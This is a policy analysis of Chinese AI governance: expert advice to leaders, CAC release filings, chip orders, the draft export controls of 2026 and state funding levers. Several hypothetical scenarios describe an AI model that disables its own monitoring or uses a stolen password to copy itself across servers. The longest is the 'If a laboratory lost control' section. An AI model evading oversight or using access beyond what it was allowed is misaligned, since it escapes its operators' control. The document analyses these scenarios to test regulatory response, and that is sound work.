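The same people often sit on several committees. In November 2017 the science ministry announced a 27-member committee to advise on the national AI plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former university president, led it, and Gao was a member. CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* also lists both men in the education ministry's AI expert group, with Gao as deputy chief of the group's advisory arm. A leader who hears the same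 opinion from two ministries and a Politburo lecturer might think that three sources agree when the opinion came from one person.

### Internal reports and ministry researchers

Most written advice probably goes through channels closed to the public. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025) divides party information into three systems. The party uses open publications to announce what it has settled. Internal publications circulate among limited groups of officials, who may use them to argue about policies still under discussion. Above both is a classified system that outsiders know very little about.

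Internal reports come from the Central Party School, the academies and other party institutions. Some are commissioned for a particular decision, and researchers submit others on their own initiative. He Yiting, then a vice-president of the party school, wrote in 2018 that internal publication was the most important way for its experts to advise decision-makers. If a leader likes a report, he may write a comment in the margin, which can be enough to make a ministry act. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Wen-Hsuan Tsai described this as a distinct Chinese way of making policy.

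These comments also give researchers a reason to write what leaders want to read, because many Chinese institutions reward staff whose reports receive one. Secrecy makes candor easier, since an author can describe a failure without embarrassing anyone in public. But authors sign their reports, and an editor usually has to approve them before they go to leaders. Internal reports are probably a better way to convey problems than to question a policy Xi has personally endorsed.

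Wang gives an example of an idea that seems to have reached Xi from military researchers. Air force theorists were already writing about a "world-class air force" in 2013 and 2014. In 2016 Xi announced that the whole army should become "world-class", and the phrase went into the next party congress report. Wang thinks the slogan very likely came from the air force research. Even here, the evidence is only that the theorists used a similar phrase first, and no document shows the idea being passed on.

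Ministries also have their own think tanks. *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, a University of Nottingham briefing from Hu Jintao's time, found that institutes under the agriculture, education, health and information ministries supplied lecturers on their own ministries' subjects. The most important one for AI is probably the industry ministry's CAICT, whose engineers know far more about actual systems than most party theorists. But if CAICT found that a test approved by the ministry had missed a dangerous ability, its report would go first to the people who had approved the test.

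### Founders in the room

Company founders can advise leaders directly, without a committee editing what they say. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended the January 2025 meeting with Li Qiang and another that Xi held with private entrepreneurs on 17 February. Xinhua named six speakers at Xi's meeting, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, but not Liang. He may have talked to Xi informally, but nothing public shows what advice he gave, if any.

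According to the People's Daily, Ren told Xi that he now worried less about China's lack of home-grown chips and core software. Two months later Xi told the Politburo that China still had weaknesses in both, so he had evidently heard less optimistic assessments elsewhere. The newspaper may also have left out any complaints Ren made.

Founders know their systems better than anyone else who meets the leaders, but they also want chips, contracts and permission to release models. Suppose a founder's engineers found that their newest model sometimes disabled its own monitoring. If he told Xi, he might get help, or he might be ordered to keep his product off the market while his competitors sold theirs. It would be safest for him to fix the problem without telling anyone. After what happened to Jack Ma's listing, few founders would want to bring the leaders criticism either.

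### From worried scientists to central texts

Concern about severe AI risk is the best test of whether scientists have influenced China's leaders, because both the scientists' statements and the later party texts are public. Three of the most prominent scientists concerned about this risk work at Tsinghua University. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, runs an AI research institute. Xue Lan studies public policy and chairs an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. He has lectured the Politburo three times, most recently on emergency management in November 2019.

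The main steps on the public record are:

- **October 2023:** Yao, Zhang and Xue joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in a paper warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The journal Science published a version in May 2024.
- **June 2024:** Xi wrote to Yao and praised his 20 years of teaching and research at Tsinghua. The published letter does not mention AI safety.
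- **July 2024:** The Third Plenum called for oversight systems for AI safety. The Economist reported the following month that the party's study guide to the decision told officials to give up growth that sacrificed safety.
- **January 2025:** One of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos, as Concordia AI (2025) noted. This was Ding Xuexiang.
- **February 2025:** The new China AI Safety and Development Association circulated documents in Paris. One of its aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI that might threaten humanity's existence.
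- **April 2025:** At the Politburo's AI session, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

An anonymous ChinaTalk analysis concludes that the thinking of Yao and Xue was clearly "finding resonance" at the top of the party. The order of events fits that conclusion, and the February and April texts are similar. But no published draft, memoir or internal report shows that the party's drafters used the scientists' work, so that link is an inference.

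Some of the similar wording has other possible sources. China's emergency response law has had a chapter on monitoring and early warning since 2007, so any official who dealt with floods or epidemics could have suggested applying the same system to AI. Xue could have too, since emergency management is one of his specialities. ChinaTalk also notes that Xi called AI an "international public good" after Xue had called AI safety a "global public good". This is probably very weak evidence of Xue's influence, because Xi was talking about sharing AI's benefits and had already promised in 2020 to make Chinese COVID vaccines a global public good.

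The two AI lecturers are another possible link. ChinaTalk points out that both have spoken about AI's dangers, and that Gao co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. But that paper appeared in 2021, so it can't show what he told the Politburo in his 2018 lecture. Zheng has warned that AI is a double-edged sword and that technology has caused disasters before. He has also listed giving machines self-awareness among the field's main challenges, a goal that many people worried about losing control of AI would hesitate to adopt.

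Officials could also have learned about severe risk without these scientists. In November 2023 China signed the British AI summit's declaration, which said that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Chinese diplomats and the science ministry had therefore accepted the general idea eight months before the plenum.

The three scientists probably helped. They had high standing in China, worked with the best-known foreign researchers and made it respectable to discuss extreme risks, so an official who wanted stronger wording could cite people whom the party already honoured. It is much less likely that any of them persuaded Xi personally. Good evidence for that would be a drafter's account or an internal report with Xi's comment on it, and either could take decades to appear.

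### What the safety association can do

Several of these experts now work together through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name means a research network, which is more accurate than "association". It connects several existing Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the US think tank IAPS. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents it as largely the work of the experts themselves.

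The association's main job seems to be dealing with institutions abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found that the association described itself as representing China in dialogue with similar institutions, and that its website was only in English. If its main purpose were to instruct Chinese companies, it would presumably have started with a website in Chinese.

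CnAISDA has no known legal power to demand a model for testing, fine a developer or delay a release. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' consent, but it has a large technical staff of its own, whereas CnAISDA seems to rely on its members. Some of those members have influence in China through their own work on tests and standards, and they would keep that influence if the association closed.

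ChinaTalk dismissed CnAISDA in 2025 as mostly a talking shop for foreigners. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* is more favourable about its experts but also sees obstacles to turning their ambition into influence. CnAISDA's foreign work could still give it some indirect influence in Beijing. The NDRC reportedly oversees the association. If British researchers told CnAISDA about a dangerous new behaviour in AI agents, for example, its members could warn the NDRC within days, though the NDRC could ignore the warning.

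### Does concentrated power distort advice?

Many political scientists think that a leader as powerful as Xi is likely to receive bad information. The argument has five premises:

1. Officials and advisers depend for their careers on the leader, or on superiors who do.
2. They therefore hide or soften news that he or their superiors would dislike.
3. News passes through several offices, and each can soften it further.
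4. The leader has few independent sources, such as a free press or an opposition, with which to check it.
5. When power is concentrated, no rival leader can take up a warning that he has rejected.

Many warnings may never reach Xi even if most officials are fairly honest. Suppose that a warning about a dangerous model must pass through four offices, and that each office passes on such warnings 80 percent of the time. The chance that it reaches Xi is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A second, independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that he receives the warning to about 65 percent. The gain would be smaller if the same few experts and offices controlled both routes.

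Research on China supports the second premise well. For *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal messages between a monitoring agency and senior officials. Citizens had complained openly online about corruption. The agency's staff rarely invented anything in their reports, but they tended to leave out wrongdoing that implicated lower officials or people connected to those officials. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), Jeremy Wallace compared provinces' reported economic growth with their electricity use, which officials had less reason to falsify. The gap between the two widened in years when provincial leaders changed.

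Michael Greenstone and colleagues found something similar in a 2022 study of air pollution. When Chinese cities replaced manual monitoring with automatic equipment, reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35 percent, although the air was no dirtier than before. This also supports the fourth premise, because the true figures appeared once the centre had a source that was harder for local officials to manipulate.

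All three studies are about officials reporting on themselves or their colleagues, so they apply best to cases such as a city hiding an accident at an AI laboratory. They apply less well to a professor who tells the Politburo that future systems could escape control, because the professor is not admitting a mistake. Since Xi has now mentioned loss of control himself, that warning is fairly safe to repeat, and some advisers may exaggerate it to please him. An adviser would need more courage to say that a celebrated Chinese model was dangerous, or that releasing models for free download had been a mistake.

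The fifth premise has the least support. Much of this evidence comes from before Xi took power or from his first years, so local officials distorted their reports under weaker leaders as well. None of the studies compares the quality of advice under a dominant leader with its quality under a divided leadership. Gore's account of the study sessions suggests that discussion has narrowed under Xi, but lecturers rehearsed for months under Hu too.

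Defenders of concentrated power reply that a leader with few rivals can act on a warning faster. He doesn't need to win over colleagues first, and ministries have little reason to delay. The pollution study partly supports them, since the central government recognised that its figures were unreliable and imposed automatic monitoring on hundreds of cities. If Xi learned that an AI agent was spreading through hospital computers, he could probably get several agencies working on it the same day.

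Speed helps only if the warning reaches Xi, and a quick decision based on a false report can be worse than a slow one. The argument for speed is therefore strongest for dangers that are hard to hide, such as a failing hospital network. It is much weaker for problems that only a company's engineers and a few officials know about, which could easily include the early signs of a dangerous AI system. Both sides can cite the zero-COVID policy, because China's leaders acted quickly at first but were slow to change course later.

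## Who can stop an AI system

Chinese authorities can keep an AI model from the public, block its transfer abroad and shut it down once people are using it. Different agencies hold these powers under different laws. The authorities have no known routine procedure for stopping a company from training a model.

| Stage | Who can order a halt | Main legal basis | Speed | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
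| Training | The developer's own ethics committee, or the state through a security review | 2023 ethics rules; Data Security Law | Unknown | None |
| Release | The CAC | 2023 rules on generative AI | Immediate, because the company has to wait for the CAC | Baidu's chatbot, 2023 |
| Export | The commerce and science ministries, or the NDRC for foreign takeovers | Foreign Trade Law; rules on foreign investment | Weeks or months | Manus, 2026 |
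| Use | The CAC, with help from police and app stores | Cybersecurity Law; 2023 rules on generative AI | Hours or days | Didi's ride-hailing app, 2021 |

### Training needs no permit

No published national rule requires a company to get the government's approval before it trains a general-purpose model. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The rules set standards for training data, such as lawful sources and respect for copyright, but regulators normally check the data when a company applies to release its model, after it has finished most of the training.

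The nearest thing to a permit is an ethics review. Under the research ethics rules of 2023, an organisation needs approval from its own ethics committee before it starts ethically sensitive work, and the committee can later suspend or end the project. For some work, a local or national authority must also convene outside experts for a second review. This applies to algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, which could arguably include a large chatbot. Each review should normally take no more than 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency.

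No ethics committee is known to have stopped a frontier model. One is unlikely to do so, because the company chooses the committee's members and pays most of their salaries.

The state could probably also use the Data Security Law of 2021 to stop an AI system. The law allows a national security review of any data processing that might harm national security, and nobody can appeal the result. Training a model is a form of data processing. But the authorities haven't publicly used the law this way, so it is unclear which agency would start a review of an AI laboratory or how long it would take.

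### Orders not to buy chips

In practice, the government has influenced training most directly by telling companies which chips to buy. It has published almost none of these orders, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters:

- **July 2025:** The CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip that the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The CAC announced this itself.
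- **August 2025:** The Financial Times reported that the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry (MIIT) had discouraged companies from buying the H20.
- **September 2025:** The same newspaper reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.
- **January 2026:** Reuters reported that customs officials had told import agents that the more powerful H200 could not enter China. About two weeks later it reported that Beijing had let several large companies buy some after all, and that the NDRC was setting the conditions.

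The reports name at least four agencies but do not identify a leader who made the final decision. The CAC seems to have given the orders in 2025, while the NDRC seems to have controlled the exceptions in 2026. Xi may have approved the general policy, since chips were part of his negotiations with Washington, but that is a guess.

Informal orders suit the government because it can reverse them in a day without admitting that they existed. They are also hard for a company to challenge, because there is no document to take to court.

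None of the reports connected these orders with dangerous AI. Officials probably wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and gain leverage over Washington. A company ordered not to buy new chips can also keep training on the ones it has. Still, if officials can phone Alibaba and stop it from buying chips, they could probably stop a training run the same way.

### How the CAC clears a model for release

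A company needs the CAC's consent before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. The 2023 rules require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot. The rules don't use the word "licence", but companies treat the filing as permission because they can't safely launch without it.

The process usually works like this:

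1. The company works out which procedure applies. An app that merely connects to another company's approved model needs only a simpler registration with the provincial CAC office.
2. It tests its own model and training data against the official security standard.
3. It sends the provincial office its test results, a description of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the model.
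4. The provincial office asks the model its own questions and may send the company away to fix problems.
5. The provincial office passes the application to the central CAC, which reviews it again, with technical institutes doing some of the testing.
6. If the central CAC is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

The company must also file details of its algorithm separately, within ten working days of launch.

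The standard sets out what officials look for. The version that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and use at least 1,000 of them in each test, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones. To discourage companies from blocking everything sensitive, the standard also requires that the model refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list of legitimate ones.

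Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions and 80 of the answers are unacceptable. The chatbot passes that part of the test with a score of 92 percent. If it also refuses 40 of 500 legitimate questions about Chinese history, it fails, because a refusal rate of 8 percent is too high.

The 2024 version also told developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for either ability. A model could therefore pass every numerical test in the document and still pose the danger Xi described when he warned about loss of control.

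The process usually takes several months. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the company had asked its competitors for advice. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, two weeks after the new rules took effect. Several competitors opened theirs the same day.

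The CAC can stop a release by not answering an application, which leaves the applicant with no refusal to appeal. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had held up the AI features that Apple and Alibaba were developing for iPhones in China. Unnamed sources blamed the trade dispute with the United States.

The filing system has two large gaps. It doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, even if the model is more capable than anything the company has released. It also isn't clear that a company must file before it posts a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, because the filing rules are about services. Companies such as DeepSeek usually offer a chatbot as well, and they have to file that.

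### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed China's first export controls aimed broadly at advanced AI models. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The previous revision, in July 2025, added ways of making lithium batteries, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

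The commerce ministry told reporters that the export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control", almost the same words Xi had used in Shanghai in July. It also said that most AI technology would remain free to export. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) includes the ministry's answers in full.

The draft would ban exports of six kinds of AI technology and require export licences for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans cover tools that write and disguise malicious code, models trained on China's most sensitive "core data", and high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems. The licences would cover the most advanced models, some agents, the design of AI chips, and methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI processors, according to Akin's *New Chinese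 Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026).

A model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

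Training a model on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety, is probably a separate reason for control under the draft. Akin, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) all treat it this way. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), seemed to say instead that a large or highly ranked model would need a licence only if the developer had also trained it on such data. The first reading is more reliable because it is based on an entry-by-entry review of the draft.

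The ranking test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk notes that the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and that a model could qualify through its overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. A mediocre but very cheap model could therefore need a licence because it is popular.

### Two models under the three tests

Consider two imaginary Chinese models, one with 750 billion parameters and the other with 3 trillion. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each token, a short piece of text. Suppose the smaller model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and the larger one 60 billion, and that their makers train both on 30 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens. For the smaller model this gives:

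6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

| Test | 750 billion parameters | 3 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations | No: 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No: 1.08 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | No | Yes |
| Global top ten | Possibly | Possibly, but it makes no difference |
| Licence needed | Only if it ranks in the top ten | Yes |

Neither model comes close to the computing threshold. According to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October had crossed it either, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A design of the same size that used all 750 billion parameters for every token would need 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations and would cross the threshold.

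For now, size is the most important test. In October, four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had at least 2 trillion parameters. A company could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion, but in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

The smaller model could still need a licence because of its training data. A separate restriction covers models of any size trained on important data, such as detailed records of the power grid. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, if the company also meets several safety conditions. Another exception covers important data that anyone can legally obtain.

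Even a model on the restricted list would need an ordinary licence only for some kinds of export. The ministry's answers distinguish these cases:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | No export control |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | No export control |
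| Publishes the model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The owner of the 3-trillion-parameter model would have to apply for a licence to supply a Brazilian bank with a private copy, but not to serve customers in Brazil from a data centre in China. Under China's existing technology-export regulations, the authorities have up to 30 working days to decide whether to allow a deal and up to 15 more to issue the licence once the parties sign a contract, which adds up to about nine weeks.

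The draft is surprisingly lenient on open-source releases, given the ministry's stated fear of misuse. A bank's private copy of a model would face a stricter procedure than a file that thousands of strangers can download, even though the private copy is much easier to control. The government probably considers the popularity of China's open models worth the risk. Technology that companies have already made public would also be exempt, which ChinaTalk thinks gives them a reason to rush out large models before the rules take effect.

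An automatic licence could still become a way to stop a release. A company would have to apply, so officials would know about the model before its release, and they could later decide to stop approving applications automatically.

### What is in force now

There is no sign that the ministries have adopted the proposed licence tests. The public could comment until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the changes as proposed, though the firm may have written the article some weeks earlier.

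Since 16 October, the day the ministries announced the rule, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The rule also covers deals that were already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). They have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

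Registration gives the ministries information and warning but no new right to refuse. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration. The ministries announced that they had introduced the requirement "upon approval" but did not say who approved it. Because two ministries acted jointly, it was most likely the State Council's leaders.

State-linked media soon claimed that the system was working. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-source release and overseas use. The headline of another Bloomberg story, The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), called this "approval", which is too strong a word because no licence requirement was in force. Stan (2026)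 noted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* that neither company had immediately replied to questions and that the news site had not verified the claim.

If the account was right, both companies finished within six days. That speed suggests the ministries wanted to reassure the industry, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a model that worried them.

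### Manus and Ant: stopping a deal

The authorities have gone furthest in business deals, where they can threaten a company's owners as well as its products. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more.

The commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on exports and investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. In April the NDRC-hosted office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

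The commerce ministry opened the case, and the NDRC's office later issued the formal order. It is not publicly known whether a more senior leader told them to act. He Lifeng and Xi both had reason to take an interest, because the buyer was a leading American company and trade talks were continuing.

The order took about four months and applied to a company based outside China. It probably worked because the founders and much of the company's early technology came from China. The October registration rule directly covers similar cases by requiring a company to register before a foreigner gains control of a listed Chinese technology. ChinaTalk says similar deals in future would also need an export licence, even if the company had moved abroad first.

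The 2020 halt of Ant Group's share sale, which Xi reportedly decided on himself, was much faster. China's securities regulator cleared the Shanghai listing on 21 October. On 2 November four financial regulators, including the central bank, summoned Jack Ma and two of Ant's executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange used its own listing rules to suspend the sale, citing the meeting and changes in fintech regulation. Ant then postponed the Hong Kong half.

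Officials did not have to find fault with Ant's technology, and its payment app kept working throughout. Blocking a planned share sale would also work against an AI company, and could leave it short of money without requiring it to switch anything off.

### Switching off a system in use

Once a chatbot is running, the CAC can order its owner to correct it, and can suspend the service if the owner refuses or the case is serious. The 2023 rules also let the CAC tell other agencies to block a foreign service that breaks Chinese law. App stores and internet companies carry out many of these orders, so officials don't need access to the model.

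The Didi case shows how quickly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can restrict a service. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could still use it, so the halt was only partial.

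The CAC also acts against many AI products at once. It said the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. Most were probably small services that had never filed.

Companies can switch off a single function even faster. In June 2025, several leading chatbots stopped analysing photographs during the hours of the national university entrance exam so that pupils could not use them to cheat. Some told users that this was to keep the exam fair. No agency published an order, and the companies may have acted on a private request or known what officials wanted without being asked.

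These methods work well when one company runs the system on its own servers, and badly when people have already downloaded the model. The CAC could have the files removed from Chinese websites and forbid companies to use them, but it could not recall existing copies.

### If a laboratory lost control

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou is training a model on rented servers in Inner Mongolia. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an engineer notices that the model, without being told to, has used an administrator's stolen password to start several copies of itself.

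For the first few hours, the engineers, their managers and the operator of the data centre are best placed to act. They can cancel the password, disconnect the servers or cut the power without the government's permission. An engineer would tell the founder, who would then have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

If the copies never left the rented servers and did no damage, the founder might have no clear duty to report them. The 2023 AI rules don't apply to an unreleased model. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are based mostly on the harm an incident causes, such as lost money, leaked records or interrupted services, so a near miss inside a laboratory may not count.

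If the copies had disrupted a hospital's computers, the company would probably have had to report it quickly. Under the same rules, an ordinary company must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial CAC office within four hours. For the gravest incidents, that office must then tell the central CAC within one hour. If everyone complies, the central CAC should therefore know about such an incident within about five hours after the company discovers it.

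| Time | Who could act | What they could do | Who would tell whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Engineers, the founder and the data centre's operator | Stop the training run, disconnect servers or cut the power | The engineer tells the founder; if the harm is serious, the company tells the provincial CAC |
| Days | The CAC, the police and MIIT | Order cloud and telephone companies to isolate infected machines | The CAC would presumably tell Cai Qi, who would tell Xi |
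| Weeks | Xi, the Standing Committee and the State Council | Pause similar training elsewhere and write new rules | Ministries report to the leaders and pass their orders to companies |

The last two rows are mostly inference, since there is no published plan for this kind of accident. The legal powers for the second row are fairly strong. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can approve temporary limits on communications in a whole region during a major public-security emergency. Such limits might contain the copies, but they would also cut off people who needed help.

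A nationwide pause in AI training would be harder to fit into existing law, because no agency has a published power to order one. Xi could probably impose one anyway within days. The ministries could enforce it by having cloud companies stop the largest training runs, which would be quicker than inspecting every laboratory. Finding smaller or secret runs could take weeks.

The founder's decision to report is the step most likely to fail. He might not report because he fears losing his company or hopes to fix the problem before Monday. The engineer, the data centre's operator or the secretary of the company's party organisation could report without him. But the operator may see only unusual traffic, and the party secretary may be a manager who owns shares in the company.

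Stopping the system would be harder still if copies had reached servers in Singapore or the United States, where the CAC cannot order anyone to disconnect them. Beijing would have to ask for help and explain what had escaped. It could use the AI incident channel it agreed on with Washington in September 2026, but it is not publicly known which Chinese office would send the message. The start-up has no known duty to warn anyone abroad.

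## What the central government can speed up

The central government speeds up AI when it gets developers the money, chips, electricity, data, people or permission they need faster than companies would have done on their own. If Alibaba would have built a data centre in Inner Mongolia anyway, for example, a cheap state loan changes who pays for it but not when it opens. Large funding announcements are therefore weak evidence that the government has sped up AI, especially when it hasn't spent the money yet.

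### The levers and who controls them

| Lever | Main body in charge | Latest figure or step |
|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | NDRC and finance ministry | A venture fund meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan |
| Domestic chips | Ding Xuexiang, with Huawei coordinating companies | First five advanced Chinese lithography machines delivered in July 2026 |
| Computing network | NDRC and MIIT | Reported plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years |
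| Electricity | NDRC and the state grid companies | Reported total of 5 trillion yuan if the plan includes the grid |
| State purchasing | Finance ministry, which writes the procurement rules | Nine Chinese AI chips cleared for sensitive sectors |
| Adoption (AI Plus) | NDRC | Targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |

The NDRC announced its fund in March 2025, and The Wire China put its size at 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion). It is a guidance fund, which uses some public money to attract other investors, so the NDRC doesn't have a trillion yuan of its own to hand out. Such funds also give the state less control than their size suggests. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined company constitutions and contracts and found that the state typically holds minority stakes in private AI firms. It influences strategy through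 board seats and preferred shares. The founders usually run the business, so the state can keep a start-up alive through a fund but can't easily dictate which model it trains.

The largest and least certain sum is $295 billion for a national network of data centres. According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the NDRC and other agencies were drafting the plan in June 2026, though its unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, and government bonds would cover much of the cost. Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, noted that neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced such a programme.

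Even if carried out in full, the plan would spend about $59 billion a year, or 8 percent of Bloomberg's $725 billion figure for American technology companies' AI spending in 2026. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because data centres cost less to build in China and the plan excludes private spending by Alibaba, Tencent and others.

Officials have published firmer plans for parts of the network. On 26 November 2026 MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC told computing providers to develop clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks*. The agencies also want a national platform that monitors computing power and allocates work.

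MIIT has a separate target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. An exaflop is a quintillion operations per second. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc tăng cường tự chủ trong ngành công nghiệp điện toán* (2026) reported that China's data chief, Liu Liehong, told a conference in November that the country had more than 3,100 exaflops of computing of all kinds. At the same conference, an industry ministry expert said AI computing had grown by 146 percent in a year. Even if AI accounted for only half of Liu's total, two more years at that pace would bring it close to the 2030 target. The target would therefore add little if that pace lasted, but it could matter if growth slowed.

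State purchasing helps chipmakers more directly. According to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, nine AI chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and others recently passed a government security review and can now be used in security-sensitive sectors. This gives Chinese chipmakers customers they might not have won on quality, but it may also slow down the people who have to use the chips.

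The central government can do less to speed up AI by providing data than many outsiders assume. Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what companies may do with government data, and that AI firms often use public, synthetic or in-house data instead.

### What AI Plus asks for

The AI Plus plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting people to use AI. In CSET's translation, its targets for 2027 are "broad and deep integration" of AI with science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and a penetration rate above 70 percent for new smart devices and AI agents. The rate should pass 90 percent by 2030, according to an English summary from China's State Council.

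It is unclear whether these percentages refer to people who use an AI agent, companies that have installed one, or new phones with AI functions. Phone makers would probably reach 70 percent without help from the State Council, while factories might miss it even with a lot of help, so an official who has to report progress has an obvious reason to count phones.

Before the August plan appeared, the Carnegie Endowment described AI Plus as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped officials and companies find resources but gave no ministry a specific task. The plan added targets and a coordinator. It probably speeds up adoption most in government offices and state companies, whose managers depend on the party for promotion. Private factory owners still have to believe that AI will pay for itself before they adopt it.

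### From order to machine

The clearest example of the "new whole-nation system" is China's attempt to build its own lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China. Chinese chipmakers instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and repeat the printing steps, which costs more and wastes more chips.

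The EUV project has gone roughly like this:

1. **Decision:** Around 2019 China's leaders began a drive for self-sufficiency in chips. The order that started the EUV project is not public.
2. **Supervision:** TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* puts the project under the CSTC and Ding. The Reuters text in Daily Sabah is more careful, saying that the project falls under a chip strategy that state media describe as Ding's. The CSTC dates only from 2023, so another body must have supervised the early years.
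3. **Coordination:** Huawei, a private company, connects the state research institutes and firms that work on the parts.
4. **People:** The project reportedly recruited former ASML engineers and copied older ASML equipment.
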